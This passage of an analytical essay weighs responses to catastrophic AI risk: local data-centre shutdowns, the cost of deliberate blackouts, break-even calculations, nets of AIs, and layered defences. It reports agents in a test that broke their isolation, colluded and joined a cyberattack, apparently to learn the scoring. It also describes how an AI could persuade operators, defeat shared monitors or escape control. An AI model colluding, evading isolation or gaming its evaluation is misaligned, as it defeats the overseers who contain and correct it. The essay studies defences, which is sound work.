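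Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate even if they knew the source of the attack. The AI in the scenario had spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance. All three would also help if the attacker turned out to be human.

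### Switching off an AI where it runs

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a local shutdown can be useful, but that people may be slow to use one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

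The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could act against the agents itself, without a pulse, an internet shutdown or a second AI to hunt them, but it did not identify them until a week after the attack had ended.

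That kind of containment depends on knowing whose agents they are, and on the owner still controlling the computers they use. If the agents had secretly copied themselves to many other companies' machines, OpenAI could have stopped only the copies on its own machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are now building emergency "kill switches", but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The best time to use such a switch is before the AI has spread, when people may have the least evidence that they need it.

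### Coverage by route

| Route | Threatening to sabotage rival projects | Emergency action against an AI that has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Low; existing models remain available | Very low; a shutdown might briefly hinder some attackers |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Partial; mostly a delay | Low with existing tools, and only after prevention has failed |
| Races and wars | Mixed; may slow the race or start a war | Worse if other states mistake it for an attack |
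| Seizure of power | Partial against a foreign state, low against a group at home | Very low; the group may control the response |
| Gradual loss of influence | Very low; today's AI stays in use | None |
| Failure of a well-meant AI in charge | Partial; makes such an AI harder to install | Low; the AI may control the infrastructure people need to stop it |

Suppose again that each route carries an invented risk of 4%, for a total of 21.7%. If threats of sabotage halved the risk from takeover, seizure of power and a failed ruling AI, and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 16.7%. But the threats would do more harm than good if they also raised the risk of a catastrophic war from 4% to more than about 9.8%. If they had only a one in four chance of working but raised the risk of war either way, the break-even point would drop to about 5.5%.

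Emergency action would change the total risk much less. If it stopped one in ten takeovers by misaligned AI, the total would fall from 21.7% to 21.4%, before counting any harm from the action itself.

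## What the loss of computing would cost, and when it could be worth it

Such an action could do enormous harm, because the computers that run AI share power lines and cables with those that run hospitals, waterworks and food warehouses. Some people might accept even the collapse of industry if the alternative were extinction. Whether they would be right depends on how many people the collapse would kill, how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, and whether that risk would return.

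### How the loss would reach people

Computing and electricity tend to fail together, because computers need power and grid operators increasingly rely on the internet and other networks to monitor the grid. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) traces what could follow a very large blackout. Some systems fail within 24 hours because they depend so tightly on other systems, while others take days or months to fail. Phones, the internet, water supplies, and oil and gas production all stop. Without fuel and communications, nobody can deliver the spare parts that engineers need to repair the grid. In the paper's example, a pandemic keeps power workers at home, but the paper also mentions that people might black out the world deliberately to stop a rogue AI.

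Water would be among the first things to run out in cities, because pumps and treatment works need electricity. Filling stations need it too, so lorries would stop even with fuel left in the underground tanks. Shops could not take card payments or order new stock. Hospital generators would run only until their fuel ran out, and patients who need insulin or dialysis would soon be in danger. The loss of fertiliser would reduce the next harvest. Denkenberger and his co-authors expect that, without preparation, hunger and thirst would drive people out of the cities and break society into smaller and smaller groups.

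Some of this is avoidable. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) finds that nearly everyone could still have water, shelter, basic healthcare and transport in the short and medium term. For example, people can boil water or treat it with bleach, and animals can pull cars. But people would have to know what to do, and the usual ways of telling them would have failed.

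A smaller loss, such as losing only the internet, would do less harm. Denkenberger and colleagues list the loss of the internet and a single nuclear electromagnetic pulse among the events that might each disable about a tenth of the world's industry.

### Could people still eat?

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) assumes that no electrical machine works and nobody repairs the grid. It estimates from historical harvests in Japan and the United States that yields would fall by about 60%. The remaining harvest would still provide 115% of the food humanity needs if people halved their food waste and stopped feeding edible crops to livestock or turning them into biofuel. Farmers would use cattle instead of tractors and plant beans and other legumes to replace nitrogen fertiliser.

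Some continents would produce too little food for their people. North America could produce about 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, but Europe only 1,300 and Africa 1,800. Cole and colleagues consider moving 440 million people between continents in wind-powered ships, though they think extra food from sources such as fishing and crop residues would probably make this unnecessary. The world has about four months of stored food, and Africa has less than two. New farmers would have to learn the work, make their tools and bring in a harvest before that food ran out. Cole and colleagues study only what is technically possible, leaving out economics and politics, so their result is not a prediction that everyone would survive.

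A later model gives smaller losses. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and measured how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the data, checked it against the rest, and then used it to estimate yields without the industrial inputs.

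| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Losses are smaller in the first year because existing diesel stocks can run farm machinery for about a year and some fertiliser is left over. Later losses reach 75% in parts of Central Europe.

Moersdorf and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the damage, because they had no usable data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Many farmers buy new seed every year from companies that could no longer supply it. The model also has an odd result: rice yields appear to rise by more than 10% without pesticides. And because it compares places where farmers are used to their methods, its results may not apply to a farmer who suddenly loses a tractor.

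Most of the deaths would depend on whether food reached people, and both studies assume that some transport continues. Neither supports the idea that the world would run out of food altogether. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a network model to compare a loss of infrastructure with a loss of sunlight, such as a nuclear war might cause. It finds that both could significantly affect the food trade, but that the loss of sunlight would probably disrupt it more. A nuclear pulse that provoked retaliation could cause both at once.

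Denkenberger co-authored all these studies and the paper in which Turchin and colleagues reject the destruction of computing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### How long would the power stay off?

The harm a blackout does depends heavily on whether it lasts a week or a year. Cole and his co-authors cite a 2004 report by the US EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, for the claim that one weapon could disable electricity over part of a continent. Recovery could be slow because the largest transformers are often custom-made. Moersdorf and her co-authors write that each takes 12 to 24 months to produce, and the factories that make them need electricity too.

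The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, reached a milder conclusion. Power Magazine reports that EPRI (2019) found that a pulse could damage electronics and cause the voltage to collapse across a region, but did not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. EPRI spent three years on laboratory tests and analysis, using attack scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and says more than 60 American utilities supported the research.

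Military and other experts objected. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) commends the institute's work but warns that policymakers who rely on its methods and conclusions will not protect the grid effectively. According to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), the review began at a meeting of nearly 200 people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry.

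Both sides may have a financial interest, since utilities might have to pay for new protection and defence specialists might be paid to provide it. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Randy Horton, one of the institute's own researchers, acknowledges that the study covered only the transmission system, while a real pulse "would hit everything". Even undamaged power lines are useless if the power stations cannot run. The study is good evidence against assuming that every pulse would cause a year-long blackout, but it does not show that the rest of society would keep working. A worldwide attack on a rogue AI would also leave fewer intact regions to send help than a pulse over one country.

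Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how food supplies depend on the grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. As a partial check, they compared the model with the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela, and they report that it predicted the effects well. They then applied it to the United States and concluded that a cyberattack on the grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, though fair distribution might prevent famine. They found that an electromagnetic pulse over most of the country could cause famine if recovery took a year.

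Venezuela's outages lasted days, not a year, and the rest of the world still had power. They are evidence of how quickly supplies start to fail, but not of what people do after months without help. Blouin and colleagues call their work a first attempt to measure how food supplies worsen as an outage continues. Even a small repair can take a long time. In California in 2013, gunfire disabled 17 transformers at one substation, and the repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million, even though everything else in the country still worked.

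### Recovery and the return of AI

Turchin and colleagues call destruction "morally unacceptable". A worldwide series of pulses would not kill people directly, but it could stop manufacturing and distribution and cause mass starvation unless society had prepared. Civilisation could then recover and build AI again, or the chaos could worsen until it ended in extinction. Turchin and colleagues therefore regard even a successful attack as risky and its effect as probably temporary.

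A complete loss of computing would block AI's part in all six routes to catastrophe for as long as the loss lasted, since each route needs working computers. But people would lose tools, such as fast vaccine production, that protect them from other disasters.

The delay could be shorter than you might expect from the destruction, because people would not have to rediscover the main ideas. They would still have textbooks and engineers who remembered how AI worked, and perhaps some undamaged chips and copies of models. But they would need a working industry before they could build large data centres again.

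Denkenberger and colleagues think that the loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A civilisation that lost its cities might still fail to rebuild, because the most accessible fossil fuels are gone, the future climate may be less stable, or people might lose essential knowledge. If it stayed small for long enough, an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could destroy it. Survivors might also turn to totalitarian government. Bad values that took hold after the disaster could become permanent once people built advanced AI, although the long delay might give them time to fade.

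### The break-even calculation

Let P be the chance that everyone dies if nobody acts, e the share of that risk which the measure removes, and D the share of people the measure itself kills. If nobody acts, the expected share of people who die is P. If somebody acts, D die from the measure, and the survivors still face a risk of P(1 − e). The expected share who die is then D + (1 − D)P(1 − e). Acting lowers expected deaths only if

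P > D / (1 − (1 − D)(1 − e)).

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Share of people the measure kills | Lowest P if it removes 30% of the risk | Lowest P if it removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 27% | 11% |
| 50% | 77% | 53% |

A measure that killed half of humanity would therefore be worth it only if extinction were more likely than not, even if it removed nearly all of the danger. A nuclear pulse might remove much less. The earlier example gave even odds to each of Vermeer's four conditions, which made the chance of all four holding about 6%. If the pulse removed only 6% of the risk and killed half of humanity, P would have to exceed 94%.

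Nobody has a reliable estimate of D. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016), losing 10% of agricultural output could lead to about 500 million deaths, or about 6% of the people now alive. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a measure that removed 30% of that risk would do more harm than good if it killed more than about 3% of people. On those figures, the measure would do more harm than good if it caused even a 10% loss of agricultural output.

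False alarms raise the threshold further, because P has to include the chance that there is no rogue AI. In the earlier example, investigators were right 90% of the time, but only half of their reports of a rogue AI were correct. Even if every real rogue AI were certain to kill everyone, P would then be 50%, too low to justify killing half of humanity in either column of the table. If the investigators were right 99% of the time, 92% of their reports of a rogue AI would be correct. To justify the measure, a real rogue AI would then need to have at least an 84% chance of causing extinction if the measure removed 30% of the risk, or 57% if it removed 90%.

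A standing plan to act would also create a risk in years when nothing was wrong. A 1% chance of a mistaken attack each year would mean a 39% chance of at least one within 50 years.

Preparation could lower D. In their 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues propose spending about $30 million on instructions, plans and an emergency radio network. Ten large transmitters and 4,000 receivers with their own power could bring messages within a day's walk or ride of 80% of the world's people. Denkenberger and several of his co-authors work at ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which also lists a 2025 study of using modified cars to generate electricity from wood gas. If such preparation reduced deaths from 50% to 10%, the threshold in the 30% column would fall from 77% to 27%.

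Preparing for a blackout would make sense even if nobody ever attacked a rogue AI, because a solar storm or a cyberattack could cause the same kind of blackout. Strengthening the grid could also save lives, at a cost of roughly $100 billion worldwide. But a stronger grid might keep an AI's computers running, whereas radios and farming instructions would help only people.

### If only extinction and the long-run future count

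Some people care most about the enormous number of lives that might exist in the future. If humanity recovers within a few centuries, they may see even billions of deaths as a small loss compared with extinction. For them, the important harm is the risk that the collapse ruins the long-run future. The same formula applies if D is replaced with the share of future value that the collapse destroys.

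Denkenberger and colleagues give two estimates of how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-run potential. They polled the audience after a talk at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and the average answer was 16%. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, estimated 7%.

| Share of the long-run future lost | Lowest P if the measure removes 30% of the risk | Lowest P if it removes 90% |
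|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 16% | 39% | 17% |

These thresholds are far lower than those for a measure that kills half of humanity, so two people who agree on every fact could disagree about whether to act. However, the estimates are weak because the poll offered only broad ranges. Half of the answers were in the 10% to 100% range, which the researchers recorded as 30%.

The long-run view also makes a temporary solution much less valuable. Delaying AI by a century would be nearly as good for people alive today as preventing a catastrophe forever, but it would do little for the long-run future if the danger returned. If half of the benefit disappeared when people rebuilt AI, a measure that removed 90% of the risk at first would eventually remove only 45%, and the two thresholds in the right-hand column would rise to 14% and 30%. If all of the danger returned, no P below 100% would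 justify the attack.

Extinction may not be the only event with lasting effects. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, find that in standard models of population, measures that don't prevent extinction can also produce lasting benefits. The harm from billions of deaths may therefore last too, even if humanity survives.

### Rights, consent and the duty not to kill

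The calculations so far treat killing someone as no worse than failing to save someone. Suppose that P is 60%, and that a measure kills half of humanity and removes 90% of the risk. Compared with doing nothing, the measure would on average save 27% of humanity and kill 20% who would otherwise have lived. To reduce expected deaths by 7% of humanity, somebody would have to kill, on average, 1.6 billion people who would have survived.

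Many people think there is a duty not to kill that is stronger than the duty to rescue. If killing one person who would have lived is as bad as letting k people die, the condition becomes

P > kD / (kD + (1 − D)e).

With k = 10, the threshold in this example rises from 53% to 92%. For a measure that kills 10% and removes 30% of the risk, the threshold rises from 27% to 79%. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people would reject such a measure at any probability.

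A defender of the attack could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, a long tradition in ethics that allows some harms people foresee but do not intend. The attackers want to destroy computers, and their plan does not depend on anyone dying. But the doctrine also requires the harm to be in proportion to the good, which is hard to claim for an attack that may well fail. Many versions also require that there be no less harmful way to achieve the same good.

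The case for an exception is strongest when extinction is almost certain, because the people the attack kills would have died anyway, and refusing to act would take away everyone else's only chance of survival. But a government would almost never be confident enough that extinction was coming, because the AI might be weaker than it seemed, or people might find another way to stop it.

People might agree in advance to an attack that improved everyone's chance of survival, but an attack might improve some people's chances and worsen others'. If it removed 30% of the risk but killed 20% of people in one region and 80% in another, it would improve the chances of people in the first region if P exceeded 45%, and of people in the second only if P exceeded 93%. At a P of 80%, people in the first region would have reason to agree and people in the second would have reason to refuse. Many of those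 who refused might live in poor countries that had no part in building the AI and no say in the attack.

Governments also have duties to the people they represent. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set catastrophe policy, and should fund measures aimed mainly at the long-run future only when people alive today are willing to pay for them. On that view, a government could not justify mass starvation by appealing to the interests of future generations if its citizens had not agreed to put those interests first.

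### Measures that people can undo

Turning off selected data centres for a few days would avoid most of these problems. Turchin and colleagues suggest that switching off powerful computers and internet connections could considerably slow the creation of AI. They estimate that there are thousands of large data centres, supercomputers, scientific centres and internet hubs worldwide, few enough for governments to plan for. They also warn that switching them off would have significant economic consequences and require global coordination. One country could still act alone against a dangerous AI in its own data centres.

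Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, are probably a critical part of any strategy against a rogue AI.

A temporary shutdown could kill people. Hospitals, emergency services and food suppliers may use the same data centres as AI companies, and sudden failures could spread. If a shutdown caused 80,000 deaths worldwide, or 0.001% of the population, and removed 10% of the risk of extinction, it would lower expected deaths whenever P, the chance of extinction without a shutdown, exceeded about 0.01%. Even if only one alarm in ten were real, and a real one had a 1% chance of ending in extinction, P would be 0.1%, ten times the threshold.

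Operators can reduce deaths further if they know in advance which machines train or run advanced AI and which support essential services. They can then move the essential services elsewhere or leave the machines that support them on. They can also practise turning the other machines off and on again, which isn't possible with a nuclear pulse.

A shutdown also gives investigators more time to check whether the alarm is real. If the alarm were false, operators could restart the machines. Companies would still lose money and might resist the next shutdown, so governments would have reason to compensate them.

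An internet shutdown is harder to undo, because reconnecting the cables would not bring back people who had died for lack of medicine or food. Estimates of the long-run harm from losing a tenth of industry also differ enormously. The poll-based model of Denkenberger and colleagues, which draws on a survey about food shortages, gives a loss of 13% of humanity's potential, while Sandberg's estimate is 0.4%. If the shutdown removed 30% of the risk, P would have to exceed 33% on the first estimate but only about 1.3% on the second.

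A local shutdown works only before the AI has spread, so governments should be willing to turn off a data centre on much weaker evidence than they would need to justify an attack on the power grid.

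## Many AIs and layered defences instead of one remedy

A local shutdown works only if somebody makes the right decision in time, and the other measures discussed so far share this weakness. The main alternative is to expect some decisions to go wrong, and to spread power and protection widely enough that no single mistake is fatal.

### A net of AIs

Turchin and colleagues imagine many superhuman AIs that jointly run an "AI police" and stop any AI that tries to improve itself without limit. An AI Nanny would do much the same job, but it would be a single system that one fault could corrupt entirely, whereas the group of AIs could keep working after losing a member.

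However, more AIs mean more chances for one to go rogue. Suppose each AI has an independent 2% chance of doing so. With 20 AIs, there is a 33% chance that at least one does. If a single ruling AI had the same 2% chance and nobody could contain it, the net would have to contain about 19 out of every 20 rogues for the 20 AIs to be as safe.

A net of AIs can contain a rogue member much more easily if its members are about equally strong. Suppose that 20 AIs start with one unit of resources each, and that one doubles its resources every week while the others don't grow. After four weeks it has 16 units against their combined 19, and after five weeks it has 32. The net would have about a month to notice and act. It might have less, because a rogue would not need to overpower the others if it could build something that quickly killed everyone. Turchin and colleagues mention an engineered virus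 and a very large cobalt bomb.

Turchin and colleagues suggest that AI teams could stay at a similar level by sharing their ideas, data and results. A team that stopped sharing would attract attention. German scientists did so in 1939 when they stopped publishing on uranium, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. But outsiders could use the shared work without sharing their own. Turchin and colleagues also cite two objections from Bostrom. Openness could speed up dangerous research, and in his model of a race, the danger is lower when there are fewer teams and when they do not know how capable they or their rivals are. So the transparency that lets teams watch one another might also make them race harder.

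The AIs must also gain more from order than from fighting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that humans and misaligned AIs would each, by default, do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though both would be better off at peace, and that certain legal rights for AIs could change this. Suppose each side gets 3 from peace, 1 from war, 4 if it alone attacks and 0 if only the other side attacks. Each side then does better to attack, whatever the other does. If trade under enforceable contracts raises the value of peace to 5, each side does better to keep the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better to attack if it expects an attack. Another problem is that AIs with property rights might eventually own most property.

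Finally, the members need different goals, so that a mistake in one member's goals does not decide the whole future. Turchin and colleagues accept that some members would then have goals that are bad for people. They hope very ambitious AIs could avoid conflict by travelling to the stars in different directions, though this would also put them beyond the reach of the AI police.

### Comprehensive AI Services

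In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general intelligence comes from a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One might translate and another design aircraft, while others develop and test new services. A translation system could use extensive knowledge of chemistry and history to translate better without having any plans for the world.

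For important questions, some systems would propose answers and others would look for faults in them. Drexler argues that collusion among the systems to deceive people would be fragile. Collusion is easiest when there are few systems, they have similar histories and aims, they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and a plot can succeed even if some of them do not take part. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems, rewarding some for exposing others, giving each one only the information its task requires, and starting it afresh each time so that it remembers no earlier interactions.

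The attack on Hugging Face shows that having many agents offers little protection if they are alike and a plot can succeed without all of them. On Drexler's account, having so many agents in the test, roughly 1,200, should have made collusion harder. But they all came from one developer and found a way to exchange messages, and the attack went ahead even though around 500 of them did not join.

CAIS also works only as long as people keep using services instead of agents. Turchin and colleagues, who favour Drexler's approach, cite the writer Gwern's argument that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act for itself, so services may eventually turn into agents. Drexler himself writes that CAIS would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. His later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies the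 model to large language models, which companies now use to run agents as well as services.

He proposes preparing the world before dangerous agents arrive. An AI that could dominate today's world might be unable to if everyone else already had equally good tools. Defenders would use AI to simulate attacks and countermeasures, deliberately biasing the simulations in the attackers' favour. They would then install defences with a wide safety margin, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and keep enough force ready to stop them.

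Drexler thinks the defenders could use enormous resources if nobody opposed their preparations. But rival governments might well oppose them, since somebody would have to control the surveillance and the force. He intends the security services to be impartial, and acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. If one body ran these services for the whole world, they would look much like the policing and world governance in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

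### Defensive technology and hardening

People can strengthen many defences without waiting for superintelligence. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed speeding up technologies that protect people instead of slowing technology down. He called this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, according to the wallet company imToken. In *The d/acc Vision*, Buterin (2024) presented the idea at a summit on biological defence, digital security, physical resilience, decentralised AI and "public epistemics", meaning ways for the public to work out what is true.

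Protection against pandemics is a good example, because several imperfect measures can together stop a disease. Suppose that each infected person infects three others. If filtered air halves transmission, that number falls to 1.5, and if masks alone cut transmission by 40%, it falls to 1.8. The epidemic still grows with either measure alone, but with both the number is 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. Filters and masks also work the same way whether a terrorist, an army or a rogue AI released the disease.

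Computer security is less one-sided, because models such as Claude Mythos Preview help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, but an attacker with a similar model could look for the same ones. Defenders benefit most if they get each new model first and can install repairs quickly, though quick repairs are hard in an old power station or waterworks. Drexler points to mathematical proofs that an operating system has certain security properties as a more durable defence. No amount of intelligence can invalidate a correct proof, but an attacker can still get around it by exploiting faulty hardware or a person with a password.

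The 2025 RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesises that people could protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Its safeguards include air gaps (keeping a computer off every network), metal enclosures that block radio signals, slow connections and cryptography. Because the AI might persuade an operator to let it in, critical actions could require several people to agree. If the AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of four people, its chance of persuading all four is one in 10,000. But a forged order from their commander that convinced one of them would probably convince all four.

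Human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. The RAND paper also expects people to keep re-evaluating their security, and thorough work of this kind could take years. Hardening therefore helps most if AI improves slowly or if people start well before they need it. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy has the same limit, because it protects a country only once the work is finished.

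| Defence | Where it helps | Against a much stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air, masks, early detection and fast vaccines | Misuse, biological war, and takeover by an AI that uses disease | Filters still work, but the adversary may choose another weapon |
| Finding and fixing software faults | Misuse, takeover, automated war | Fails if the adversary finds faults faster |
| Proven software | Misuse, takeover, automated war, seizure of power | The proof holds, but people and hardware remain weak points |
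| Air gaps and approval by several people | Misuse, takeover, seizure of power | Weak if the adversary can persuade or threaten all of them |
| Stored food, local power and isolated refuges | Recovery from most sudden disasters | Fails if the adversary hunts for survivors |
| Better public information | War, seizure of power, gradual loss of influence | Weak if AI persuades people better than people do |

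Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, but his January 2025 essay also proposes legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" applied to industrial hardware, Coinlive reports. In the essay, the pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. He wants to keep the pause in reserve in case AI improves faster than the defences.

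### Three layers and their common failures

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover if it does. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that the response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once both have.

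Halving any of these three numbers halves p, so people should spend money wherever halving is cheapest. A large asteroid would do global damage at once, leaving little for a response to achieve, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most dangers, each layer becomes harder to improve as people spend more on it, so a large enough budget does best when divided among all three.

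As with Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, the protection that layers provide depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If three layers each fail 20% of the time and do so independently, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If a single cause can defeat all of them, they may fail together up to 20% of the time, and at that rate the second and third layers add nothing. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the next table, a common cause sometimes defeats every layer at once. Otherwise the layers fail independently, at whatever rate keeps each layer's total failure rate at 20%.

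| Chance of the common cause | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

If the common cause has a 5% chance of occurring, the layers are nearly seven times as likely to all fail together as they would be if they were independent. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would lower that risk only from 5.4% to 5.1%, but halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.9%.

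The formula p = c × g × e still gives the right answer here, because g and e are failure rates given that the earlier layers have failed. With a 5% common cause, c is 20%, g is 37% and e is 73%. An engineer who tested each layer separately would find a 20% failure rate for each, multiply the three, and wrongly report 0.8%.

Unlike an earthquake, a capable adversary can look for ways to make several layers fail together, which makes such failures more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that sets out to kill everybody as an "agency risk", and note that it can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. It could wait until it was ready to attack every layer at once. It might also use the same skill to defeat several layers. For example, an AI that is very good at persuasion could mislead the inspectors meant to prevent a disaster, and then the officials meant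 to respond to it.

An adversary could also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of getting past all three layers, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. An adversary that learned from its failures would do better, though defenders who noticed the attempts could learn too.

Defenders can themselves cause several layers to fail together. If they use the same AI model to screen software, detect attacks and direct the emergency response, one hidden flaw could disable all three. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the simpler example of keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, which would be a mistake. Their formula also leaves out the possibility that one layer weakens another. In a pandemic, travel restrictions might slow the research that would make the disease survivable.

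Layers of defence need to differ in kind so that they don't share the same weaknesses. A filter, a mathematical proof and a village with its own food and water share few weaknesses, while three AI monitors from the same company may share nearly all of theirs. Varied layers should work well against terrorists and against early, clumsy rogue AIs. The later layers would probably fail together against an AI far more capable than all its opponents combined, so most of the protection has to come from preventing such an AI.

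### When no AI misbehaves

Defences of this kind assume an attack or an accident. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch describes a catastrophe with neither, in which competition to automate gradually displaces people and eventually kills them. He calls the process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" because if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place.

Small differences in growth could be enough for automated firms to dominate the economy. Suppose fully automated firms start with 10% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while firms that keep people in charge grow by 5%. The automated firms would have 53% of the economy after 50 years and 92% after 100. Turchin and colleagues describe the writer Scott Alexander's similar worry about an "ascending economy", in which market agents destroy human values for the sake of growth. They add that market forces can destroy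 traditional cultures more effectively than weapons.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. Institutions have served people partly because they needed their cooperation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work and the fighting, and its owners paid the taxes, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. People can now use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies. This would become harder if companies that no longer needed people also shaped the news and paid for election campaigns.

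Every AI in these accounts could do exactly what its owner wanted, which would leave the AI police with nobody to stop and the layers of defence with no attack to detect.

One reply is that owners with truly helpful AI would not let this happen, because their systems would warn them where competition was leading and help them agree on something better. On this view, a company that destroys its own shareholders must have an AI that misunderstood what they wanted. The reply has some force against the most extreme version, in which everybody dies, but less against a slow loss of influence. An owner may understand the warning and still automate, because holding back alone would ruin the firm without changing the outcome. There might also be no AI working for people who own nothing.

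Drexler also thinks competition gives leaders little reason to hand over their strategic decisions. Speed matters in tactical choices, such as how a car avoids a crash, but quality matters more in strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people could choose among them without falling behind. Senior leaders will also probably want to keep their authority. But if the AI's first suggestion is nearly always best, investors may replace a leader who often rejects it. Leaders could then approve whatever the AI suggests, even though they still have the right to decide.

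Neither reply removes the danger, though nobody knows how large it is. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much AI can acquire. Measurement would at least show whether people had started to lose influence, but the limits would have to apply to competitors who might gain by ignoring them.

In the running example, which has an invented total risk of 21.7%, many AIs and layered defences might remove 60% of the risk from misuse, 40% from takeover, 30% from war, 50% from seizure of power and 70% from a failed ruling AI. If they left the risk of gradual loss of influence unchanged at 4%, the total would fall to 13.2%. If competition among many AIs tripled that risk to 12%, the total would be 20.5%, and most of the benefit would disappear. If that risk rose above about 13.4%, spreading power would increase the total risk.

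### How much cooperation is enough?

Governments could preserve people's influence by taxing automated firms and sharing the proceeds, or by reserving certain decisions for humans. A country that did this alone might fall behind, so the rules would have to cover its main competitors. At the growth rates above, a country that broke such an agreement would have an economy about 5% larger after one year than if it had complied, and 59% larger after ten. The other countries would need to detect the violation and respond within a few years, while they were still strong enough to force it to stop.

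Turchin and colleagues call a stable net of AIs a "Multipolar Singleton", because constant negotiation and trade among its members would produce global coordination. Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require a single ruler, so the net would meet it if its members together held all the powers of a singleton.

Countries might make a narrower agreement, on a minimum tax on automated firms and joint action against rogue AIs, and still disagree about everything else. Any member could leave, though it might lose access to the others' markets and chips. If the members had most of the world's economy, the agreement could slow the loss of human influence a good deal, but it could not guarantee success, because a large enough member might accept the penalties and leave anyway.

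Making the arrangement permanent would be much harder, because the members would have to stop one another from leaving, find every new competitor, and extend the rules whenever technology opened a way around them. They would then have most of a singleton's powers and the same danger of making a mistake that nobody outside could correct. If several members had to consent to each decision and kept enough power to resist the rest, the group would still have a protection that a single ruling AI lacks. But a member strong enough to resist a bad rule could also break a good one, so the members would have to choose how much reliability to give up to keep their mistakes reversible.
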